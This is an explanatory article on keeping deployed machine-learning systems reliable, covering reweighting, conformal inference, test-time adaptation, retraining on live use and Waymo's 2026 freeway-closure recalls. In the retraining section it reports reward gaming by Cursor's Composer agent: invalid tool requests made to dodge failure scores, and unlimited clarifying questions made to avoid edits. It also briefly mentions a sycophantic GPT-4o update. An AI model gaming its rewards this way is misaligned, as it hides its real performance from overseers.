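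The system also needs a safe fallback for situations it wasn't prepared for. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. Handing over to a person takes time, and a car at 100 km/h covers about 280 metres in the ten seconds a distracted driver might need to work out what is happening. Handover suits decisions that can wait for a person, such as those on insurance claims.

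For a coding assistant, the safe action is to suggest nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company Cursor taught its Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit, when to stay silent. In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and nothing for silence. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

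0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on other factors, such as the size of the suggestion. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the old model had made 1,000 suggestions and programmers had accepted 300, the new one would have made 790 and they would have accepted about 303. The new model mostly withheld suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

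### Reweighting the training data

When the mix of inputs changes, developers can retrain the model on its old examples but count some of them more heavily. They need the old labelled data and a sample of unlabelled live inputs. Each example gets a weight equal to the density ratio:

w(x) = p_live(x) / p_train(x)

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by the ratio of its input's probability in live use to its probability in training. If the right answer for each input hasn't changed, the weighted average loss on the training data estimates the live loss. The same correction makes crash rates from adversarial traffic match those from natural traffic.

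Take the crude spam filter that blocks every message with a link. Links appeared in 20% of its training messages and now appear in 50% of live ones. Messages with links get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the others get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The filter was wrong about 20% of the first group and 5% of the second, so its weighted error on 1,000 training messages is

(200 × 2.5 × 20% + 800 × 0.625 × 5%) / 1,000 = 12.5%

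That is the true live error rate, and the calculation needs no live labels.

Weighting corrects the estimate here, but it wouldn't change the filter, because blocking links is still the best rule. Weighting changes a model that has to compromise between groups. Suppose a clinic's software can give only one estimate for the length of every visit, and visits average 10 minutes for adults and 20 for children. If 80% of the patients in the training data are adults, the software learns to estimate 12 minutes. If half of today's patients are children, weighted training raises the estimate to 15. A model that took age into account would be right about both groups without weights.

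In practice, developers have to estimate the ratio. They can train a classifier to tell live inputs from an equal number of training inputs. If it gives an input a probability c of being live, the ratio is c/(1 − c). For messages with links, c is 500/700, so the ratio is again 2.5. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing work assumes the ratio either has an upper limit or is known exactly.

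Large ratios make a weighted average noisy even when they are estimated correctly. If links had appeared in only 1% of 1,000 training messages, ten messages would each get a weight of 50 and together carry half the total weight. The weighted average would be about as noisy as an ordinary average of 40 messages. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a common compromise, which raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, the average would be about as noisy as an ordinary average of 600 messages, but messages with links would carry 9% of the weight instead of 50%.

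Reweighting can correct for inputs that have become more common since training, but not for kinds of input that the training data lacks. If spammers start sending QR codes and the training data contains none, p_train(x) is zero and there are no examples to weight. *Stratified Learning* (2021) explains that the method assumes every kind of live input could also have appeared in training.

*Learning under Target Shift* (2026) notes that under label shift, the weight depends only on the answer. In the training data, 80% of spam and 5% of good mail contained links. If 6.5% of live messages now contain links, the live share of spam, s, satisfies 0.8s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.065, so s is 2%. Spam has therefore fallen from 20% of mail to 2%, while good mail has risen from 80% to 98%. Reweighting by these ratios lowers the probability that a message with a link is spam from 80% to 25%, so the filter should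 now deliver it. This repair doesn't require retraining, but it gives the wrong result if spam itself has started to look different.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Developers can also correct the stated uncertainty without changing the predictions. Suppose a hospital forecasts that it will need 38 beds tomorrow. It finds that 90% of its past forecasts were off by no more than four beds, so it reports a range of 34 to 42. This is a simple form of conformal prediction. About 90% of the ranges will contain the true number if new days resemble the old ones, but perhaps only 70% will if conditions change.

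Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the range after every outcome. Let α be the target miss rate, here 10%, and let err(t) be 1 if the true value fell outside the range at step t and 0 if it fell inside. The range at step t is wide enough to contain a share 1 − α(t) of past errors, and

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

The step size γ was 0.005 in their experiments. Here are the first few days for a hospital that starts with two misses.

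| Day | α(t) | Share of past errors the range would contain | Was the true number in the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 90.00% | No |
| 2 | 0.0955 | 90.45% | No |
| 3 | 0.0910 | 90.90% | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0915 | 90.85% | Yes |

Each miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss. The ranges keep widening until misses happen about one time in ten.

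The guarantee holds whatever happens to the data, and the proof is short. If α(t) falls below zero, the range becomes infinite, a miss is impossible and α(t) rises again. If it goes above 1, the range is empty, every outcome is a miss and α(t) falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which limits how far misses can outnumber or fall short of the target in total. After T steps,

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

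With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 181/T. It falls to one percentage point after 18,100 forecasts, or almost 50 years of daily forecasts. A step size of 0.05 shortens this to about five years, but a single miss then widens the next range by 4.5 percentage points of coverage.

Results in practice can be much better than this worst case. Gibbs and Candès forecast the volatility of 12 stocks, and the adaptive ranges kept coverage near 90% for all of them, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when fixed ranges failed. They also replayed the 2020 US presidential election, predicting Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 counties arranged from east to west. Coverage from the fixed method dropped whenever the count moved into a new time zone, while coverage from the adaptive method stayed close to 90%. But coverage for the stocks swung much more widely when they used an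 error measure that didn't divide the errors by the predicted volatility.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it covers only the average over the whole stream, not the chance that a particular range is right. A forecaster who gave an infinite range on nine days out of every ten and an empty one on the tenth would meet a 90% target exactly. More realistically, a hospital's ranges could cover every ordinary day and miss every day of an epidemic, as long as epidemics made up a tenth of all days. The method also needs the true answer after every step, so it suits a hospital that can count its beds the next morning but not a bank forecasting loan defaults.

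### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation changes the model itself while it is running, using only unlabelled live inputs. Many later methods build on Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, designed for image classifiers. Tent makes the model more confident by reducing the entropy of its predictions:

H = −Σ p log p

Tent updates a model after release to lower the entropy of its predictions, a measure of their uncertainty. A prediction split 60–40 between two classes has an entropy of 0.67, and one split 90–10 has 0.33. Wang and colleagues chose to minimize entropy because more confident predictions are usually more accurate.

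1. Take a batch of live images. The network's normalisation layers, which rescale each feature to a standard average and spread, recalculate both from this batch.
2. Make predictions and measure their average entropy.
3. Adjust a scale and an offset for each feature in the direction that lowers the entropy. These make up less than 1% of the network's parameters.
4. Use the adjusted network on the next batch.

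On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial noise, blur and similar damage, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for the first step alone. But when a network trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers, Tent raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. If most predictions are wrong, making them more confident reinforces the mistakes.

The entropy is also lowest when the network assigns every image to one class with complete confidence. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, saw this happen under severe noise. They also found that adaptation could do harm when a stream mixed several kinds of damage, arrived in small batches or contained long runs of the same class. All three conditions are common in live use and distort the averages that the normalisation layers calculate.

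Adaptation fails more often than short tests had shown. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested leading methods on streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual test, in which the kind of image damage gradually changes. All but one of the methods eventually did worse than a network that never adapted. The paper proposes restoring the original network after every 1,000 batches.

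| Method | Accuracy, easiest streams | Accuracy, hardest streams |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 1.5% |
| Recalculating averages and spreads only | 42.6% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| EATA, which keeps parameters near their original values | 48.2% | 8.7% |
| Resetting every 1,000 batches | 49.3% | 9.6% |

Later methods haven't solved the problem. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) compared 13 existing methods and combinations on the same kind of stream. Eight did worse than the unadapted network on at least one of three difficulty levels. *ADVMEM* (2025) found that most methods' performance dropped severely on sequences that follow one object through a video, as real camera footage often does.

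Resetting the network at regular intervals prevents lasting damage, but it also discards everything useful the network has learned, and accuracy drops just after each reset. Lim and colleagues reset only when the network's predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes, and they start with the layers nearest the output, where the damage tends to begin. Their method reached 22.2% accuracy on the hardest streams, compared with 15.4% for the best earlier method.

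By contrast, *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse in three methods on small photographs, though only at the stream length it tested. It also found that every method did worse than the unadapted network when certain kinds of damage were mild. Test-time adaptation therefore makes most sense for a large, temporary change, such as fog on a camera, with a reset rule and an unadapted copy for comparison. Running it unsupervised for months would be a mistake.

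### Retraining on live use

Unlike the earlier repairs, labelled live cases add new information about the right answers. A team collects failures, finds out what the system should have done, adds these cases to the training data, retrains, tests the result on old and new cases, and releases it. This resembles DAgger, except that users often take the place of the expert.

Coding assistants are well suited to being improved after release because programmers correct them all day. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese company Tencent that turns those corrections into training examples.

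1. When the assistant makes a suggestion, record the code just before and just after the cursor.
2. Watch the space between them until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code.
3. Treat whatever is now in that space as the right answer.
4. Have a language model cut it down to a piece short enough to suggest at once, and have another check remove unreliable examples.
5. Train the assistant to produce that piece from the original context.

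Programmers accepted 25.7% of the assistant's suggestions before this training and 35.7% afterwards. Performance kept improving as the team added data, and the gains carried over to programmers outside the company. However, the method treats whatever code a programmer ends up with as correct, so the assistant can also learn the programmer's bugs.

Cursor repeats the cycle much faster for Composer, its coding agent. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from people's use of the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then tests the new version for lost abilities and releases it if the results are good. The whole process takes about five hours. The team uses live data mainly because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person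 using it.

In a comparative test with live users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains from this one round were modest, but Cursor can release several versions a day.

Composer also found ways to game the rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is a sensible fallback, but the reward didn't limit how often Composer did it, and its rate of editing would have fallen sharply if the team hadn't noticed the trend.

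GitHub had similar trouble with Copilot, its coding assistant. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, an early version of its training made the model write too many comments because the reward favoured longer suggestions. Aiming for a high acceptance rate favoured short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many suggested characters people keep, and its newer model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

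*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them to the public, and in week-long trials seven of the eight increased how much people used the characters. If each release had been equally likely to raise or lower use, the chance of at least seven increases would have been 3.5%. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions also fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

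This is good evidence that repeated retraining can keep improving whatever a company measures. Engagement is a questionable measure, though, since people may talk longer to a character that flatters them. Meta found users' reactions too noisy and relied mainly on trained annotators' judgments, which gives some protection against rewarding flattery.

### Forgetting and contamination

Training on recent failures can damage skills that nobody meant to change. The new examples move any parameter that reduces their loss, including parameters that older tasks depend on. Developers can mix old examples into every round, or they can penalise changes to important parameters. Lim and colleagues use the second approach during test-time adaptation, adding a penalty to the loss:

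penalty = λ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is a parameter's current value, θ̄ᵢ is its average over earlier adaptation, and Fᵢ estimates how strongly the predictions depend on it. If one parameter has an F of 10 and another an F of 0.1, moving the first a given distance from its average adds a hundred times as much to the penalty as moving the second the same distance. In the experiments, removing this penalty lowered average accuracy only from 38.3% to 37.8%, while replacing the selective resets with full ones lowered it to 35.4%. Keeping more of the network through selective resets therefore helped more than using the penalty to recover what resets had erased.

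Tests for lost abilities often miss small losses. To reliably detect a drop in accuracy from 95% to 94%, a team needs about 8,000 separate test cases for each version. Suppose every release lowers accuracy on some older task by a tenth of a percentage point. A comparison with the previous version would almost never detect the drop, but at one release every five hours, the loss would reach ten points in three weeks. Teams that release often therefore also need to compare each new version with a much older one.

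Live data also increasingly contains the system's own output. In Tencent's method, the code a programmer leaves behind may include suggestions that the assistant wrote. Training generation after generation of models on such material can cause model collapse, in which rare kinds of output disappear. (Researchers use the same name for an adapting classifier that assigns everything to a few classes.)

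Suppose one document in 10,000 is of a rare kind, and each new model trains only on 10,000 documents written by the last one. Even if every model copies the proportions perfectly, there is a 37% chance that the first sample contains no document of that kind. If so, neither the next model nor its successors will ever produce one. If people write 1,000 of the 10,000 documents anew each round, the rare kind can return, but a new human-written example will appear only about once every ten rounds.

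*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that models inevitably collapse when trained only on synthetic data, and that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows errors building up over successive training rounds when only 10% of each round's data is fresh. According to the review in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), some studies find that the error levels off when developers keep all the old data and add synthetic data to it, while others argue that this only delays the collapse.

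Production systems are in a better position than these experiments, because people reject or correct much of what the model writes before it becomes training data. This filtering protects against bad output more than against a loss of variety. A programmer who accepts an adequate suggestion may never write the unusual solution they would otherwise have chosen.

### Does repeated repair converge?

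Some developers expect a system to become reliable if they keep fixing what goes wrong. Each repair removes a class of failures, and a fix for one case often helps with others like it. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor argue that live use also helps to correct bad rewards. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, but real users complain, so each attempt to game the reward becomes "a bug report". Weekly retraining kept the Perth hospital simulation's bed forecasts accurate for years, which also supports this view.

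Critics reply that fixes cover only the cases people have seen, and that every update creates a system nobody has tested. Koopman gives the example of a car that can meet 100,000 rare kinds of surprise. Fixing everything found in a billion miles removes only about 1% of the danger. After withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI concluded that no launch is "small", since even subtle changes can matter a great deal to users.

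A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let r be the number of failures per million uses. Suppose each round of repair removes a share f of them and introduces g new ones:

new r = (1 − f) × old r + g

If each round of repairs removes a fraction f of the failures and adds g new ones, the failure rate r approaches g/f over many rounds. A system that starts with 10 failures per million settles at 5 if each round removes 20% and adds 1. If each round removes only 2% and still adds 1, the rate climbs towards 50, so the repairs make the system worse. The optimists expect f to stay large and g to be small. The critics expect f to shrink once the common failures are fixed, because each remaining kind of failure accounts for so little of the total.

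Developers could measure both numbers by running the old and new versions on the same random sample of live inputs and having people grade the answers without knowing which version produced them. Cases that only the old version got wrong give f, and cases that only the new version got wrong give g. Using the same inputs also prevents a change in the world from being mistaken for an effect of the update. Rare failures would require an enormous sample, so developers would need to sample more heavily from situations where they already suspect problems, then weight the results to correct for that choice.

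A second experiment would test whether fixes generalise. A team that has found 200 kinds of failure could train on a random 100 of them, then check whether the other 100 also become less frequent. If they do, fixes also help with cases people haven't seen. If only the first 100 improve, the critics are right about that system. The team should also record whether each failure after release is of a new kind, one it had already fixed, or one that an earlier version handled correctly. A falling share of new kinds would suggest convergence, while a steady share would suggest a heavy tail.

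The companies' published results don't include these measurements. Cursor, GitHub, Tencent and Meta mostly report averages over ordinary use, which depend mainly on common cases. Those averages support the optimists' view of common failures but provide little evidence about failures that occur once in a million uses. These rare failures matter most for a system that can injure someone, and Waymo's software repairs have to address them too.

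## Driverless taxis and closed freeways, April to November 2026

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, updated its software in June 2026 because its cars kept driving into freeway construction zones, but by October they were doing it again. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) quotes Andrew Hawkins of The Verge, who recalls that companies assumed freeways would be the easy part, with no jaywalkers and no left turns across oncoming traffic.

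### Phoenix, the Bay Area and the June recall

On 11 April a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone. The same thing happened five more times on 19 April. Waymo described the incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. The closures were planned, so Waymo could in principle have known about them before any car arrived. An internal safety committee began meeting on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

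On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered lanes under construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes. On 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all of which had the fifth generation of its driving system and could use freeways without a driver. Waymo owns all these cars, so the recall consisted of a software update and some changes to how it ran the fleet.

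The update made the software better at recognising freeway construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures earlier and to let remote staff help more if a car entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

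Freeway driving restarted on 25 June, according to NHTSA, but passengers waited about another month. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July, and *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) described it as gradual.

### The failures return

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. This figure comes from the company's next recall filing, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo released another software update on 6 November. According to the filing, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), the update would "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". On 9 November, three cars drove into freeway lanes marked as closed by cones.

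California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, objected in particular to three cars that had entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Sataua dates the incident to 5 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, places it in the week before publication, which better fits the three cars of 9 November. If the later date is right, the incident happened despite the update rather than before it.

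According to Rivers, a Waymo car tried to overtake a police traffic break the day after Burlingame. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars zigzag slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, holding back traffic while crews clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, but the first time he encountered one, he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car.

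The DMV's order took effect on 11 November and barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. A spokesman told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones with workers and equipment, even after the corrective actions that followed the May incidents. The order will stand until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem.

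Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips nationwide. It had allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November and, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), announced them the next day. Each appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The closed-lane recall covers both the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system, so the problem extends beyond the cars Waymo recalled in June. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, and Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a permanent one.

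Waymo's filings describe 13 entries in April and May and 11 in October and November. Without the number of closures that the cars handled correctly, these totals don't show how much the June update helped. If the cars encountered 1,000 closures in the first period and 5,000 in the second, the failure rate fell from 1.3% to 0.22%. If they encountered 1,000 each time, it fell only to 1.1%. The case therefore doesn't show whether repeated repair makes a system reliable, but it does show that the June update was not enough.

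### Did the software miss the closures or outrank them?

In its June filing, Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. For the April incidents, Waymo says only that the cars did not recognise the closure signs. For the May incidents, it gives both causes without saying how many of the seven cars each one explains. Wilkins quotes an official description of the autumn fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which is also consistent with both causes.

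The two causes need different fixes. If the software didn't recognise the closures, the training data may have contained too few similar ones. The network may also have learned a shortcut, such as relying on a large illuminated arrow that some closures lack. Training on more recorded or simulated closures could help with either problem.

If the software recognised the cones but ranked another hazard above them, more pictures of cones would help little. A car might swerve through a gap in the cones to keep away from a lorry. Engineers would have to change how the software weighs one danger against another. A poor weighting could come from a hand-written rule, from the human driving in the logs, or from a simulator that penalises collisions heavily and driving into closed lanes only lightly. These are guesses, because Waymo's training data and simulation results are not public.

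A heavy tail of rare situations is a weaker explanation than it first appears, because roadworks are among the best-known difficulties in automated driving and Waymo's engineers certainly had a category for them. Crews can lay out signs and cones in many ways, though, so particular layouts could still be rare. The April cars drove past signs on a ramp and the May cars drove between cones, so fixing the first mistake would not necessarily have prevented the second. Two examples are too few to show how many rare layouts there are.

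The failures also came in clusters, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Cars running much the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the 24 entries may represent far fewer separate situations. Human drivers are less prone to repeating each other's mistakes in this way, but company staff who notice the first car's mistake can send the others another way.

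The traffic break is a better example of a rare situation. Police improvise it on an open road, without cones or signs. Waymo's June update improved the response to emergency vehicles, but the filing describes this improvement as applying when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Taken literally, that would exclude a patrol car weaving across an ordinary stretch of freeway. We can also only guess whether this explains what the car did.

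### School buses, floods and hand signals

Waymo's other recent recalls provide some evidence on whether its cars tend to miss hazards or mishandle them.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped or began to stop, then drove on too soon | Software, installed 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | About 3,800 | Slowed for the water but didn't always stop | Weather limits and new maps while Waymo developed a final remedy |
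| Construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed freeway zones | Software, installed 16 to 29 June |
| Closed lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving for now |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Software, installed before the filing |

In the flood case, the car had detected the hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which the car, on faster roads, slows but does not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. Quartz (2026) traces the recall to an empty car that drove into a submerged lane in San Antonio during extreme weather in April. According to NHTSA, all affected cars had the interim weather limits and updated maps by 20 April. Those limits narrow the operating domain, and their effectiveness depends on how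 well Waymo can predict where water will collect.

The school-bus recall is similar. US drivers must generally wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes set off again before the lights went off or the arm went in. The filing lists 12 citations and no collisions, and adds that Waymo had designed the software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles. Two sensible rules, to wait for the bus and to clear the road, may therefore have conflicted.

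A company can collect targeted data on school buses by hiring one, parking it and recording it from every angle. That would help if the cars were misreading the lights or the arm, but much less if they were reading them correctly and a rule about priority vehicles was overriding the result. The recall establishes that Waymo installed an update on the affected cars, but not that the update worked. Testing that would require comparing violations per bus encountered before and after 17 November 2025. Installation on every affected car is weak evidence by itself, because the June freeway update was also installed on every affected car and Waymos were back in closed lanes by October.

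These cases suggest that recognising a hazard is often only part of the difficulty. Hogan argues that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules. He asks what a car should do if it loses sight of the officer directing traffic, or if the person waving it through a red light isn't an officer. He expects Waymo to learn such things one recall at a time, as human drivers learn from experience. That is plausible for situations that recur recognisably, but he also thinks there are "a million more what-ifs".

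### The crash record

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By the company's count, reported by Sataua, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance, 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

This record is compatible with California's order because the company counts crashes, while the DMV was responding to dangerous situations that had not yet led to one. Waymo says none of the autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not change its crash figures even if those figures ran to November.

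The average would barely have changed even if all 13 of the construction-zone entries in April and May had injured someone. If comparable human drivers would have caused 1,000 injury crashes over those 270 million miles, an 82% reduction would leave 180. Adding 13 would bring the total to 193, still a reduction of about 81%. An average over all driving can therefore look excellent while one uncommon situation remains very dangerous, especially for a small group such as road workers.

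The absence of collisions is not very reassuring either. Eleven independent entries without a collision would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about one in four such entries ends in a collision. Three of the autumn entries happened on the same day, so they may not be independent, and that limit is probably too low.

The mileage also comes from a mixture of roads. Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California only in November 2025, after years of testing, and it now gives more than half a million rides a week on surface streets. Most of the miles were probably driven on city streets. If so, the 82% is good evidence about those streets but much weaker evidence about freeways, especially freeways with roadworks.

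Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the technology on the road today may differ from the technology that drove many of those miles. Nearly all of the 270 million miles came before the June update reached the whole fleet. Koopman makes the same objection to long safety records in general.

Reimer's point weakens the figures but doesn't make them worthless. An 82% reduction over many versions of the software suggests that Waymo usually releases versions that crash less than people do. The latest version is unlikely to have lost all of that advantage on ordinary streets. But this offers no reassurance about closed freeways, because they barely affect the average. Reimer also thinks human performance is only a starting point, and that companies will need cars that are "magnitudes safer" to expand.

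For closed freeways, a more informative figure would be how many closures cars running the current software enter per thousand they encounter. Waymo could collect much of this data with specialists behind the wheel, without putting passengers at risk. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 closures without a failure, so test drivers would have to seek out roadworks.
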